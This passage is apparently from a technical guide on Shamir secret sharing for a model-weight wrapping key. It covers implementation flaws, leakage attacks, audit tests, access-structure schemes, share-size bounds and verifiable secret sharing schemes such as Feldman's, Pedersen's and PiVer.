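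Rejecting zero coefficients is a subtler mistake, and it began as a security recommendation. If the dealer draws 0 as the coefficient of x², the parabola becomes a straight line, and two holders can find the secret by drawing the line through their shares. When a 32-byte key is shared byte by byte, this happens to at least one byte in about 12% of 3-of-5 splits. Heiderich and Conde rated it a high-severity flaw in 2023, and the wallet company Privy, which owns the library, changed the code to reject zeros.

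But the two holders can't tell when it has happened. A line through the shares of holders 1 and 3 reaches 21 at x = 0, but they have no reason to think 21 is more likely than any other key. If they know that the dealer never uses 0, they can rule out 21, so the precaution breaks perfect secrecy.

Ruling out one candidate does little harm if the dealer splits the key only once. But each time the dealer splits the same key again with new coefficients, the same two holders can rule out a random wrong value, which may be one they have already eliminated. A byte has 255 wrong values, and eliminating all of them takes 255 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/255) splits on average, or about 1,560.

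Cure53 later estimated that recovering a secret takes 500 to 1,500 splits under ideal circumstances, according to RustSec's *Bias of Polynomial Coefficients in Secret Sharing* (2024), an advisory about the sharks library, which had the same flaw. The figure can be lower than 1,560 because an attacker can test the last few candidates. For a 32-byte key, 500 looks too low because about 36 wrong values would remain for each byte, leaving far too many combinations to test. After 1,500 splits, an average of about 25 million combinations would remain for the whole key, which a computer can test quickly.

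MacPherson (2025), in *Allowing zero leading coefficients in our open-source SSS library*, recounts how the advice changed. Another firm, Cypher Stack, objected to the rule in July 2023, but Privy and Cure53 analysed the question together and kept it. Cure53 reversed its recommendation in April 2024, and Privy dropped the rule in January 2025. MacPherson maintains that Privy's product was never at risk, because an attacker would have needed the same key to be split thousands of times. A weight key is probably not at risk either if the dealer splits it again only when a holder leaves. A system that split it again every hour would reach 1,500 splits in about nine weeks.

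Software can also get the number of coefficients wrong. GitLab's *Threshold value is ignored (all shares are n=3)* (2022) describes a library that always used a threshold of three, whatever the user chose. A developer who asked for 5-of-9 would have got 3-of-9. Recovery with five shares would still have worked, since any three of the five points determine the parabola.

### Small leaks from many shares

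The secrecy proof covers an attacker who has up to k − 1 complete shares and knows nothing about the rest. An attacker might instead learn a little about every share, for example from a device's power consumption or response time. Heiderich and Conde noted one possible source of such leaks in Privy's library, which multiplied bytes by looking up the answers in tables. The share determines which table entries the program reads, and another program on the same machine may be able to infer those entries from the processor's cache. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used key store, also had a timing flaw in its Shamir code.

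In the byte field, leaking a small part of every share can reveal the secret. In 2016, Venkatesan Guruswami and Mary Wootters published a method for repairing lost data in storage systems that also works as an attack on secret sharing. With 255 holders and a threshold of 128, an attacker can compute the whole secret byte from one suitably chosen bit of information from each share, or 255 bits in total. An attacker with 127 complete shares has 1,016 bits but learns nothing about the secret.

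The danger comes from the field's characteristic, the number of 1s that must be added together to get 0. In the byte field it is two, because 1 exclusive-or 1 is 0. Addition in this field never carries from one bit to the next, so single bits of the shares can combine into single bits of the secret. In a 3-of-5 split with the usual numbering, the Lagrange weights of holders 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, so the secret is the exclusive-or of their shares. An attacker who learns the last bit of each of these three shares can compute the last bit of the secret.

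Arithmetic modulo a large prime mixes the bits more thoroughly, but it doesn't fully prevent leaks. Venkitesh (2026), in *Partial Derandomization for Leakage-Resilient Shamir’s Secret Sharing over Composite Order Fields*, describes an attack on additive shares that uses only the last bit of each share. Modulo a prime, the attack's advantage in telling two secrets apart is (2/π)ⁿ for n holders, or about 10% for five. In fields of characteristic two, it can tell the secrets 0 and 1 apart every time.

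Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin proved that Shamir's scheme can resist an attacker who learns any one bit of information about each share, provided that k is a large enough fraction of n. Venkitesh reports that later work lowered the required fraction to 0.69, which a 4-of-5 split (0.8) exceeds but a 3-of-5 split (0.6) does not. However, the protection becomes strong only as the number of holders grows, so the theorem guarantees little for a group of five.

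With a smaller threshold, security depends on the indices. Venkitesh cites a 2025 result by Nguyen that, in fields such as the byte field, Shamir-type schemes are either almost perfectly secure or completely insecure against an attacker who reads individual bits of the stored shares. Venkitesh gives a way to compute all the indices from one random starting value so that reading one bit from each share reveals nothing. For five holders and a field of 2²⁵⁶ elements, his bound means that fewer than one starting value in 2²⁰⁸ fails. The byte field is too small for the bound to guarantee anything, even with two holders.

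A designer worried about such leaks should therefore share the key as a single 256-bit element instead of 32 separate bytes, and choose the indices carefully. The threat is remote for shares on smartcards in separate safes, since the attacker would need measurements from several devices. It is more realistic when the holders are servers that use their shares every day, particularly on rented machines that also run other customers' programs.

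### Tests for an auditor

Restoring the key from enough shares is the test that every developer runs, and most of these bugs pass it. An auditor can do better with a copy of the software and some test keys:

1. Recover the key from every possible group of k holders. There are ten such groups in a 3-of-5 split. Then do the same for a few other thresholds, in case the software ignores the setting.
2. Check the length of the shares. A byte-wise share of a 32-byte key should have 32 bytes plus the index and any header. Shares that grow with the index suggest ordinary integer arithmetic.
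3. Try to recover the key from k − 1 shares, using a separate program that treats k − 1 as the threshold. For a byte-wise split, the result should match the real key in one byte out of 256, purely by chance. Over 3,125 splits of a 32-byte key, that means about 390 matches among 100,000 bytes. If there are none, the software is rejecting zeros, and if every byte matches, the real threshold is too low.
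4. Split the same key twice and compare the results. All the shares should be different. Then calculate the coefficients from k shares and check that they don't repeat each other or any part of the key.
5. Enter forbidden indices, both when splitting and when recovering. For the running example, these are 0, 97 and the pair 3 and 100. The software should refuse them with an error message instead of crashing.
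6. Change one share and recover the key. The combiner will get a wrong key, and the surrounding system should notice before it wraps anything with it.

These tests can't show that the coefficients are unpredictable, because a generator that starts from a guessable number can produce output that looks random. The auditor also has to read the source code to trace where the random numbers come from, and can check there that the code draws coefficients from the entire field. A comment in Docs.rs' *vsss-rs 5.4.0*, the source code of a current Rust library, requires this, "including zero". The auditor should also look for table lookups and branches that depend on a share, because they can leak the share through timing even when every result is correct.

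## Setting rules for which groups may recover the key

A k-of-n split treats all holders alike, but a company may care who they are. Suppose holders 1 and 2 belong to the security team and holders 3, 4 and 5 to other departments. The company wants any three holders to be able to recover the key if at least one is from the security team. A 3-of-5 split would also let holders 3, 4 and 5 recover it, and a 4-of-5 split would prevent any group of three from doing so.

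An access structure is the complete list of groups that may recover the key. If a group is on the list, every larger group that contains it must be too, because the larger group can ignore the extra shares. Shares therefore can't enforce a rule such as "any two officers, unless the auditor is present".

The minimal groups, which stop qualifying if any member leaves, therefore determine the whole access structure, as Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* points out. The company's rule has nine minimal groups, which are all ten groups of three except the one made up of holders 3, 4 and 5.

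### Four ways to build the rule

Shamir suggested giving senior people several shares of an ordinary split. Here, the dealer can give each security officer three shares and everyone else two, and set the threshold at seven. An officer and two others then have the seven shares needed to recover the key. The two officers alone cannot recover it, and neither can the three others, because each group has only six shares.

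This method fails once there are four holders from other departments, whatever the weights. Officer 1 must reach the threshold with holders 3 and 4, and officer 2 must reach it with holders 5 and 6, so the six weights must total at least twice the threshold. But the two officers must stay below the threshold on their own, and so must the other four holders, so the same total must be less than twice the threshold. Tassa (2007), in *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, objects more generally that with weighted shares, a large enough group of junior holders can recover the secret without a senior one.

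*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) describes how to write the rule as a formula and split the key by following the formula's structure. At an AND, the dealer splits the value into additive shares, one for each side. At an OR, both sides get the same value, and at a threshold the dealer uses Shamir's scheme. The company's rule is "any three of the five holders AND at least one of the two officers". The dealer can split the key 42 into 30 + 12, share the 30 among the five holders with a 3-of-5 split, and give the 12 to both officers, for a total of seven shares.

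The dealer could also work from the list of minimal groups, splitting 42 into additive shares for holders 1, 3 and 4, then splitting it again with new random numbers for each of the other eight groups, which takes 27 shares in all. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 that some list of this kind can implement any access structure. By Benaloh and Leichter's account, their scheme corresponds to a slightly different list, which works like Shamir's padlocks. For each of the largest groups that must not qualify, the dealer makes one piece of the key and gives it to everybody outside the group. Here there are eight such groups (holders 3, 4 and 5 together, and the seven pairs that include an officer), so the dealer gives out 23 shares. In the worst case, each of n holders needs on the order of 2ⁿ shares.

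Tassa's scheme needs only one share per holder. The dealer uses the same polynomial as before, 42 + 15x + 7x², and gives the two officers its values at 1 and 2, which are 64 and 3. The other three holders get the values of its derivative, 15 + 14x, at 3, 4 and 5, which are 57, 71 and 85. The key, 42, doesn't appear in the derivative, so these three holders learn nothing about it from their shares. But any two of them can work out the coefficients 15 and 7, and officer 1 can then compute 64 − 15 − 7 = 42. Two officers and one other holder can also recover the key, by solving three equations for the three coefficients.

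The table gives the total number of shares for two security officers and either three or eight other holders.

| Method | Three others | Eight others |
|---|---|---|
| Several shares per officer | 12 | impossible |
| Nested splits | 7 | 12 |
| Separate split for each minimal group | 27 | 192 |
| Derivatives | 5 | 10 |

### Numbering the holders in the derivative scheme

The drawback of the derivative scheme is that the numbers assigned to holders now affect who can recover the key. *MULTISS* (2025), a French-language proposal for long-term storage over quantum key distribution networks, illustrates the scheme with a bank vault that requires three employees, including a manager. It numbers both the managers and the ordinary employees starting from 1, so manager 2 and ordinary employee 1 can open the vault without a third person.

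Employee 1 and manager 2 can recover the key together because the slope of a parabola halfway between two points equals its average slope between them. Employee 1 knows the slope at 1, which is 29 for the polynomial above, so the curve rises by 2 × 29 = 58 between 0 and 2. Manager 2 knows the curve's value at 2, which is 100 (3 modulo 97). Subtracting 58 gives the key, 42. For the same reason, managers 1 and 3 can't recover the key with employee 2, because they can already calculate employee 2's share from their own.

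Tassa avoids both problems by giving every senior holder a lower number than any junior holder and keeping the numbers small compared with the prime. For a threshold of three, the largest number must be less than half the prime, so at most 48 when working modulo 97. A junior holder numbered 49 would have the share 22, and officer 1 could subtract it from their own share, 64, to get the secret, 42, without a third holder.

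Tassa's guarantee covers a smaller range of participants' assigned numbers as the threshold rises. With a 128-bit prime, it covers numbers up to 1,234,795 for a threshold of five, but only up to 38 for a threshold of eight. Assigning random numbers from a large prime field also works, with a negligible chance of failure.

The scheme fails if the key is shared one byte at a time. In GF(256), the field used for bytes, 1 + 1 = 0, so the derivative of 7x² is zero and all the junior holders get the same share. An officer and two junior holders then can't recover the key.

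### A company policy in full

Nested splitting is more flexible than Tassa's scheme, which handles only ranked levels of holders. Suppose a company has three security officers, two executives and five directors. It wants two officers and one executive to be able to recover the wrapping key, or four directors if the others are unavailable. The dealer splits the key 42 as follows, modulo 97:

1. The OR comes first, so both routes get the full value, 42.
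2. The officers' route is an AND. The dealer writes 42 as 30 + 12, with the 30 chosen at random.
3. The dealer shares the 30 among the officers 2-of-3, using the random line 30 + 50x. Their shares are 80, 33 and 83.
4. Each executive gets the 12.
5. The dealer shares the 42 among the directors 4-of-5, using the random polynomial 42 + 10x + 3x² + 5x³. Their shares are 60, 17, 40, 62 and 16.

Officers 1 and 2 compute 2 × 80 − 33 = 127, which is 30 modulo 97, and either executive adds 12 to get 42. Directors 1 to 4 use the Lagrange weights 4, −6, 4 and −1 to get 240 − 102 + 160 − 62 = 236, which is also 42 modulo 97. Ten people hold one share each, whereas splitting the key separately for each of the 11 minimal groups would take 38 shares.

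One officer, both executives and three directors are six of the ten holders, but together they learn nothing about the key. The officer's share doesn't reveal the 30, and the 12 is useless without it. The directors are one share short. Combining the two sets of shares doesn't help, because the dealer drew the random numbers for each split independently. Benaloh and Leichter's proof applies this argument at every level of the formula.

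The directors' route protects the company against losing the officers' shares, but it also gives a thief another way to get the key. The company can still recover the key after losing any three holders' shares, but a thief needs to steal only three holders' shares if those holders form a group permitted to recover the key.

### Linear schemes as matrices

All of these methods are linear, which means that each share is a weighted sum of the key and the dealer's random numbers. The dealer can write the weights as a matrix with one row for each share. For Tassa's scheme with the key 42 and the random numbers 15 and 7, it looks like this:

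| Holder | Row | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (officer) | 1, 1, 1 | 64 |
| 2 (officer) | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 6 | 57 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 8 | 71 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 10 | 85 |

For example, holder 3's share is 0 × 42 + 1 × 15 + 6 × 7 = 57. In nested splitting, a holder may have several rows.

A group can recover the key if multiples of its rows add up to 1, 0, 0 modulo 97. For holders 1, 3 and 4, the multiples are 1, 45 and 51. The same multiples of their shares add up to 64 + 45 × 57 + 51 × 71 = 6,250, which is 42 modulo 97, the key. If no multiples work, the group learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key the same number of sets of random numbers would have produced the group's shares.

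Linear schemes also suit threshold decryption, because a weighted sum of exponents becomes a product of powers. In the earlier ElGamal example, the first number of the ciphertext was 221. Each holder raises it to the power of their share, and the combiner raises the three results to the powers 1, 45 and 51 and multiplies them. The product is 221⁴², or 169, the value needed for decryption, and nobody has computed the private key, 42. A company can therefore use any of these rules without reassembling the wrapping key.

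### How large the shares can get

Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb call a scheme ideal if every share is as short as the secret. Some rules have no ideal scheme, such as Benaloh and Leichter's rule for four holders, A, B, C and D, which lets A and B, B and C, or C and D recover the key.

Suppose every share were as short as the key, and fix A's share. Each possible share for B then gives a different key, and each pairing of B's share with its key allows only one share for C. If C's share varied across these pairings, A and C together could rule out some keys, which the rule forbids. So A's share must determine C's. Since C and D can recover the key, A and D could recover it too, which the rule also forbids.

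*Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026) gives the best general bound on share size in linear schemes. For any rule over n holders, some linear scheme limits each share to at most 2^(⌈n/2⌉ − 1) + 1 field elements, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. With 256-bit elements, this maximum is 17 elements (544 bytes) for ten holders and about 17 MB for 40.

The construction is short. An earlier version of the paper, *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (2026), describes it in full:

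1. The dealer divides the holders into a left half and a right half.
2. For every set T of right-hand holders, including the empty set, the dealer draws a random number and gives it to the right-hand holders who are not in T.
3. For every set U of left-hand holders, the dealer adds to the key the random number of each T that would not form an allowed group with U. The dealer splits the result additively among the members of U. If U is empty, every right-hand holder gets the result.

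An allowed group can recover the masked key for its left-hand members. It can also remove every mask on that key, because for each set T whose random number is used as a mask, the group has a right-hand member outside T. If it had no such member, the whole group would fit inside one that isn't allowed. A group that isn't allowed lacks the random number for the set of its own right-hand members, and that number masks every version of the key the group can assemble.

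Linear schemes can't do much better in general. Over any fixed finite field, they need shares that grow roughly as 2^(n/2) for almost all rules. This bound comes from counting the possible schemes, which doesn't identify a particular rule. However, *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023) credits Robere, Pitassi, Rossman and Cook with an explicit rule for which linear schemes need exponentially long shares.

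Without the restriction to linear schemes, Nir lowers the growth rate slightly, to about 2^(0.494n) for a one-bit secret. The previous record, from 2021, was 2^(0.585n). One building block, a linear scheme for rules whose minimal groups all have the same size, came out of Nir's conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But nonlinear schemes lack the simple route to threshold decryption, so the lower rate is mainly of theoretical interest.

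The minimum share length that any scheme must use is far less clear. *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026) constructs rules for n holders under which at least one share must be at least n/6 + 1/2 times as long as the secret, and all the shares together at least n²/9 + 2n/3 times as long. Williamson developed the main argument with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. The result improves on László Csirmaz's bounds from the 1990s by a logarithmic factor. With 30 holders, these rules require the largest share to be at least 5.5 times as long as the key, while Nir's linear scheme allows for shares up to 16,385 times as long.

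Larsen and Simkin describe a widely held conjecture that exponential growth in share length is unavoidable. They also prove that some rules require either exponentially long shares or an exponentially long description of how to recover the secret.

A dealer who accepts computational secrecy can avoid this growth in principle. *Succinct Computational Secret Sharing for Monotone Circuits* (Lu, Nassar and Waters, 2025) presents a scheme whose shares don't grow with the number of gates in the rule's circuit. The scheme relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works but is still far too slow for ordinary use.

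None of this should be a problem for a company with ten holders and a rule that fits in one sentence. The worst cases are rules with no short formula, which people would struggle to write down, let alone check.

### Rules that admit the wrong group

Even a short rule can fail when one person has two roles. If the company's first security officer is also one of its two executives, that person and one other officer can recover the key, although the rule was meant to require three people. An officer who is also a director is less of a problem, because the two roles are on different sides of the OR and their shares can't be combined.

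A weighted scheme can allow unintended groups to recover the key when the staff changes. If a fourth person from another department receives two shares in the scheme above, like the other three, the four together hold eight shares. That exceeds the threshold of seven, so they can recover the key without a security officer.

Some rules can't be enforced by giving people different numbers of shares. Suppose a company wants the key to be recoverable only by groups that include both of its London officers or both of its New York officers. Benaloh and Leichter show that the London officer with more shares and the New York officer with more shares will always be able to recover the key together, which the rule forbids.

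A holder with several shares is also a more valuable target, because one theft takes them all. In Shamir's example, a company president has three shares and the threshold is three, so a thief who steals the president's shares can recover the key. If a holder with several shares loses them, that also uses up several of the share losses the scheme can survive.

An auditor can catch these mistakes by having a program list the minimal groups:

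1. List the people, and under each name all the shares that person holds.
2. Go through every possible group of people and test whether its shares can recover the key. For a linear scheme, this means checking whether multiples of the group's rows add up to 1 followed by zeros.
3. Keep each group that qualifies but would stop qualifying if any one member left.
4. Sort the results by size and compare them with the groups that the company meant to allow.

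Ten people can form 1,024 groups and 20 can form about a million, few enough for a computer to check quickly. For the company with officers, executives and directors, the program should find 11 minimal groups, the smallest with three members. If one person is both an officer and an executive, it will find eight minimal groups, two of which have only two members.

Testing the actual rows also exposes errors that can't be seen in the written rule, such as the pair that can open the vault in *MULTISS*. The auditor should repeat the test whenever someone joins, leaves or changes jobs, since any of these can change the list even if nobody edits the rule.

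## Detecting false shares from the dealer or the holders

When Shamir shares produce the wrong key, the combiner can't tell who is to blame. Holder 3 may have returned 54 instead of 53, or the dealer may have given holder 3 the wrong number.

Suppose the dealer, through a bug or on purpose, gives holder 5 the share 2 instead of 1. The four groups of three without holder 5 still recover the key, 42. The other six groups recover five different wrong keys:

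| Holders | Recovered key |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 26 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 6 |
| 1, 4, 5 or 2, 3, 5 | 43 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 77 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 48 |

If the shares are only a backup, nobody may notice a false share from the dealer for years. The developer's key service keeps unwrapping data keys with its own copy of the wrapping key while the shares sit in safes. Holders 1 and 2 leave and destroy their shares, and the service later loses its copy. Holders 3, 4 and 5 return exactly what they received, but the combiner computes 48, which is the wrong key. The tag check on the wrapped data key fails, and nobody can open the weight file again.

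A holder who submits a false share makes the tag check fail in the same way, but the other holders still have their correct shares. Any three honest holders can recover the key once they know whose share to leave out.

Feldman (1987) pointed out in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that signing the shares only helps detect false shares from the holders. A signature proves that a share came from the dealer, but the dealer can sign a wrong share. Verifiable secret sharing (VSS) lets holders check their own shares on arrival and one another's at recovery. Chor, Goldwasser, Micali and Awerbuch introduced VSS in 1985, but their scheme required the parties to exchange messages whose length grew exponentially with the number of corrupted holders. Feldman's scheme requires messages only from the dealer.

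### Feldman's scheme

The modern version adds one public message to a Shamir split. For the polynomial 42 + 15x + 7x², it works like this:

1. The dealer raises 16 to each coefficient modulo 389 and publishes the results: 16⁴² = 25, 16¹⁵ = 278 and 16⁷ = 171.
2. The dealer sends each holder their share privately. Holder 3 gets 53.
3. Holder 3 computes 16⁵³ and compares it with 25 × 278³ × 171⁹. Both are 42 (that this is also the key is a coincidence).
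4. A holder whose two results differ complains publicly. The dealer must then publish that holder's share for everyone to check, and the holders reject the dealer if it fails.
5. At recovery, the combiner checks every share in the same way and discards any that fail.

The results match because the product in step 3 is 16 to the power 42 + 15 × 3 + 7 × 9, and that exponent is f(3). If the dealer gave holder 5 the false share 2, holder 5 would get 256 on one side of the check and 16 on the other, and would complain on the day of the split. If holder 3 returns 54 at recovery, the combiner raises 16 to that share, gets 283 instead of 42, and asks another holder for a share.

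A dishonest dealer can't make a false share pass the check, even with unlimited computing power. Each published value is 16 to exactly one power from 0 to 96, so the three values fix a single polynomial, and only shares on that polynomial pass. Complaints don't endanger an honest dealer's secret, because only corrupted holders would complain, and the attacker already has their shares.

All the holders must see the same published values, or the dealer could show holder 5 a different set that fits the share 2. In *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, Chen and Lindell (2024) have the holders send one another the values they received and stop if any copy differs. They also make the dealer prove knowledge of the coefficients, a step that simple implementations sometimes omit. Their version remains secure when most holders are corrupt, but a corrupt holder can prevent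 the split from finishing.

The check shows that the shares fit one number, but not that this number is the wrapping key. With an ElGamal key, the first published value, 25, is the public key, so the holders can compare it with the public key that the training cluster uses. With a symmetric wrapping key, there is no public key to compare, so the holders should use their shares to unwrap a test data key before anyone relies on the shares.

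### What the published values reveal

With an ElGamal key, publishing 25 reveals nothing. The other two values let anyone compute 16 to the power of each holder's share, which is harmless as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Chen and Lindell therefore regard the disclosure as useful in this setting, although cryptographers often call it a flaw of the scheme.

A symmetric wrapping key normally has no public counterpart, so publishing 16 to the power of the key creates a new way to attack it. Like a stored hash, the published value lets anyone test guesses at a short password. Even a random 256-bit key becomes only as safe as the discrete logarithm problem is hard, so a developer who chose AES-256 partly for its quantum resistance would lose that protection.

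Feldman's original version avoids part of this problem. The dealer hides the secret in a few bits of a random exponent that are as hard to guess as the discrete logarithm is to compute. With a 1,000-bit prime, each round of sharing carries about 10 bits, so a 256-bit key takes 26 rounds. A dealer today could instead share one random exponent and hash it to get the symmetric key. Neither approach stops a quantum attacker.

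### Pedersen's second generator

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) describes a scheme that hides the coefficients completely by combining each with a random number. The scheme needs a second group generator whose discrete logarithm nobody knows. This example uses 13 as that generator.

The dealer draws a second polynomial, say 10 + 6x + 5x², and publishes 16⁴² × 13¹⁰ = 142, 16¹⁵ × 13⁶ = 125 and 16⁷ × 13⁵ = 79. Holder 3 gets two numbers, 53 from the first polynomial and 73 from the second. To check them, holder 3 computes 16⁵³ × 13⁷³ and 142 × 125³ × 79⁹, which are both 249.

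Nobody can learn anything about the key from the value 142, because for every possible key, exactly one random number produces 142. For example, 16⁴³ × 13²² is also 142. Two holders can't learn the key even with unlimited computing power, so secrecy is as strong as in Shamir's scheme. However, each share is twice as long.

The dealer can now cheat if they know the logarithm of the second generator. This group is small enough that anyone can easily find that 13 = 16⁸. The dealer can then give holder 3 the false share 54 along with 85 instead of 73, and the check still produces 249. A holder who knows the logarithm can cheat the same way at recovery. In Pedersen's scheme, a trusted centre or a joint coin-flipping protocol chooses the generator, and designers today often derive it by hashing a public phrase. An auditor should find out how the generator was chosen, because a dealer who picked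 it alone could pass off any share.

With Feldman's scheme, an attacker who saved the published values and later has a quantum computer can compute the key, but still can't make a false share pass the check. With Pedersen's scheme, the published values reveal nothing about the key even to this attacker, who can, however, make false shares pass. The check on a key shared today would therefore be unreliable at a recovery 20 years from now if attackers had quantum computers by then. Pedersen's scheme can't keep an ElGamal private key secret from a quantum attacker, who can compute it from the public key.

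Pedersen also proved that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can unconditionally guarantee both secrecy and consistent shares. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power can't make inconsistent shares pass the public check, then two equally powerful holders in a 3-of-5 split can try every possible share for a third holder until one passes. That share, combined with their own, must give the right key.

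### Correcting false shares at recovery

With enough shares, the combiner can identify false ones without any published values. McEliece and Sarwate observed in *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* (1981) that Shamir's shares form a Reed–Solomon code, which is a type of error-correcting code. The combiner can therefore recover the key from n returned shares, e of which are false, as long as n is at least k + 2e.

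In the 3-of-5 example, this method can correct one false share. If holder 3 sends 54, the other four shares still lie on one parabola, which gives the key 42. No other parabola passes through four of the five shares, because it would meet the first at three or more points, and three points determine a parabola. The method also corrects a dealer's mistake, such as holder 5's share of 2, as long as all five holders respond. With four shares, the combiner can detect one false share but not identify it, and with only three it cannot detect any.

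Two liars among five holders can block recovery or, worse, make the combiner accept a wrong key. Suppose holders 1 and 2 add 6 and 2 to their shares and send 70 and 5. These two points lie on the parabola 54 + 8x + 8x², as do the honest shares of holders 3 and 4. Because four shares fit the same parabola, the combiner accepts 54 as the key and blames holder 5, whose share was honest. The liars don't need to know anyone else's share, because the numbers they add depend only on the holders' indices. To tolerate two liars with a threshold of three, the company needs seven holders.

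### Checking the dealer by comparing notes

If an attacker controls t holders and k is t + 1, the condition for error correction becomes n ≥ 3t + 1. With that many holders, they can also detect a dealer who gives out false shares, without assuming that any computational problem is hard. Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a blog on distributed computing, explains the method, which Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson published in 1988. The method requires private channels between the holders and a way to broadcast to all of them.

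The dealer chooses a polynomial in two variables, x and y, and gives each holder a polynomial instead of a single number. In a symmetric version of the running example, now with seven holders, holder 1 might get 64 + 18x + 11x² and holder 3 might get 53 + 30x + 37x². The constant terms are their ordinary Shamir shares. Holder 1 evaluates their polynomial at 3, and holder 3 evaluates theirs at 1. Both get 23. The results should match because swapping x and y leaves the dealer's polynomial unchanged.

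Every pair of holders makes this comparison. If two holders disagree, they say so publicly, and the dealer must reveal the disputed values. The holders accept the split if at least n − t of them are satisfied after this. At least t + 1 of those are honest, which is enough to determine the key, and error correction handles any false shares submitted at recovery.

*A Survey on Perfectly-Secure Verifiable Secret-Sharing* (Chandramouli, Choudhury and Patra, 2021) covers schemes of this type for networks with and without guaranteed delivery times. Rabin and Ben-Or's scheme needs only an honest majority but has a tiny chance of error. Seven holders have to make 21 comparisons, which is easy for servers but inconvenient for people with smartcards.

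### Checking shares with hashes

A dealer could also publish a hash of each share. Holders then can't change their shares without being detected, but the hashes don't show that the shares fit one key. Different groups of honest holders may therefore recover different secrets, as *Π* (Baghery, 2023) points out about a 1998 scheme.

Baghery's solution uses a second random polynomial as a mask. With 10 + 6x + 5x² again as the second polynomial, it works as follows:

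1. The dealer hashes each holder's values of the two polynomials together. For holder 3 these are 53 and 73.
2. The dealer hashes the five results to get a challenge, say 30.
3. The dealer adds 30 times the key polynomial to the mask, which gives 9 + 68x + 21x² modulo 97, and publishes this sum with the five hashes.
4. Holder 3 receives only the 53. The published polynomial is 14 at x = 3, and 14 − 30 × 53 leaves 73. Holder 3 hashes 53 and 73 together and compares the result with the published hash.

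The dealer must fix all the shares and masks before learning the challenge. If the shares don't fit a parabola, the masked values can fit one for at most one challenge. If they fit for two, subtracting one set from the other would show that the shares fit as well. A dealer's chance of getting false shares past the check is therefore 1 in 97 here and about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ in a real system. The byte field is too small for this check because it allows only 256 challenges, so a dealer could keep trying new masks until the challenge was one that the false shares would pass. Byte-wise shares don't work with Feldman's or Pedersen's check either, because those checks need shares modulo the group's order.

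If the secret is a short password, each hash also needs an extra random value to prevent guessing.

| | Feldman | Pedersen | Baghery, with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer publishes, for 3-of-5 | 3 group elements | 3 group elements | 5 hashes and 3 coefficients |
| Each holder keeps | 1 number | 2 numbers | 1 number, for a random key |
| Can a quantum attacker compute the key from this? | yes | no | no known way |
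| Can a quantum attacker pass off a false share? | no | yes | no known way |

### Letting outsiders check the shares

All these checks require holders to look at their shares. If a holder puts an unopened envelope in a safe, a bad share can go unnoticed until the company needs it. Chen and Lindell raise this problem for backup holders who are offline during the split. Their solution is publicly verifiable sharing, in which the dealer encrypts each share under its holder's public key and publishes the ciphertexts with a proof that they contain correct shares. Anyone can check the proof, including an auditor or regulator who holds no share.

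Berry Schoenmakers's 1999 scheme works this way. Suppose holder 3 has the private key 10 and the public key 13¹⁰ = 348. The dealer publishes 25, 278 and 171 as before, along with holder 3's encrypted share, 348⁵³ = 96. Anyone can compute 16⁵³ = 42 from the first three values without knowing the exponent 53. The dealer also publishes a proof that the same exponent turns 16 into 42 and 348 into 96, without revealing that exponent.

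Holder 3 uses the private key to turn 96 into 13⁵³ = 223. Three holders can combine such values into 13⁴² = 93 without learning the 42. They can hash 93 into a symmetric wrapping key but can't use 93 as an ElGamal private key. By Baghery's count, checking Schoenmakers's proof for five holders takes about 30 exponentiations, compared with 10 for Baghery's version.

Baghery, Knapen and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-Constructed Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* that outsiders can also check the recovered secret. A speaker at a NIST workshop (2020) suggested using the method to store secrets across loosely related organisations. It would suit a weight key divided among a developer, a cloud provider and a government agency.

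However, the encrypted shares are now public. A thief no longer has to break into a safe to get them, and needs only three holders' private keys, or a quantum computer if the encryption relies on discrete logarithms. A company that wants only its auditor to check the shares could send the auditor the ciphertexts instead of publishing them.

### The PiVer proposal

Brandão and Peralta list verifiable and publicly verifiable sharing among the building blocks that NIST wants. *PiVer* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of schemes based on Baghery's method, with versions that use discrete logarithms or hashes.

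They tested 256 holders with a threshold of 128 on a laptop, using a single processor thread:

| Sharing one secret | Dealer's time | Each holder's check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Shamir | 0.34 ms | none |
| Hash-based | 0.83 ms | 0.002 ms |
| Discrete-log alternative to Feldman | 2.17 ms | 0.007 ms |
| Discrete-log alternative to Pedersen | 2.92 ms | 0.009 ms |

The test didn't include the original Feldman and Pedersen schemes, in which the work of checking a share grows with the threshold. Speed hardly matters for one wrapping key and five holders. The hash-based version is attractive because it resists quantum attacks with almost no overhead.

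In the PiVer-PC variant, the dealer also publishes a commitment to the secret, which could tie the shares to an ElGamal public key. According to slides by Baghery, Atapoor and colleagues (2026), this variant currently works only with a discrete-log commitment, so it reveals the key to a quantum attacker. The PiVer-Q2 variant extends the checks to rules other than "any k of n", but only if no two disallowed groups together include every holder. The rule requiring a security officer among any three holders fails this condition, since the two officers form one disallowed group and the other three holders form another. The rule for officers, executives and directors also fails it. A 4-of-5 split fails too, because the base scheme needs an honest majority and this split has to allow for three corrupt holders.

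PiVer is still a preview. Its Rust code has run only in tests that simulate all parties on one machine and assume every message arrives. NIST (2026) had not confirmed the deadline for full submissions when it last updated its project page.

### Choosing a check

If the company trusts the dealer, it can use plain Shamir shares and have the dealer test that every group of three shares recovers the key before deleting it. This catches bugs such as holder 5's wrong share. Transmission errors can still occur, so each holder should confirm a hash of the share they received.

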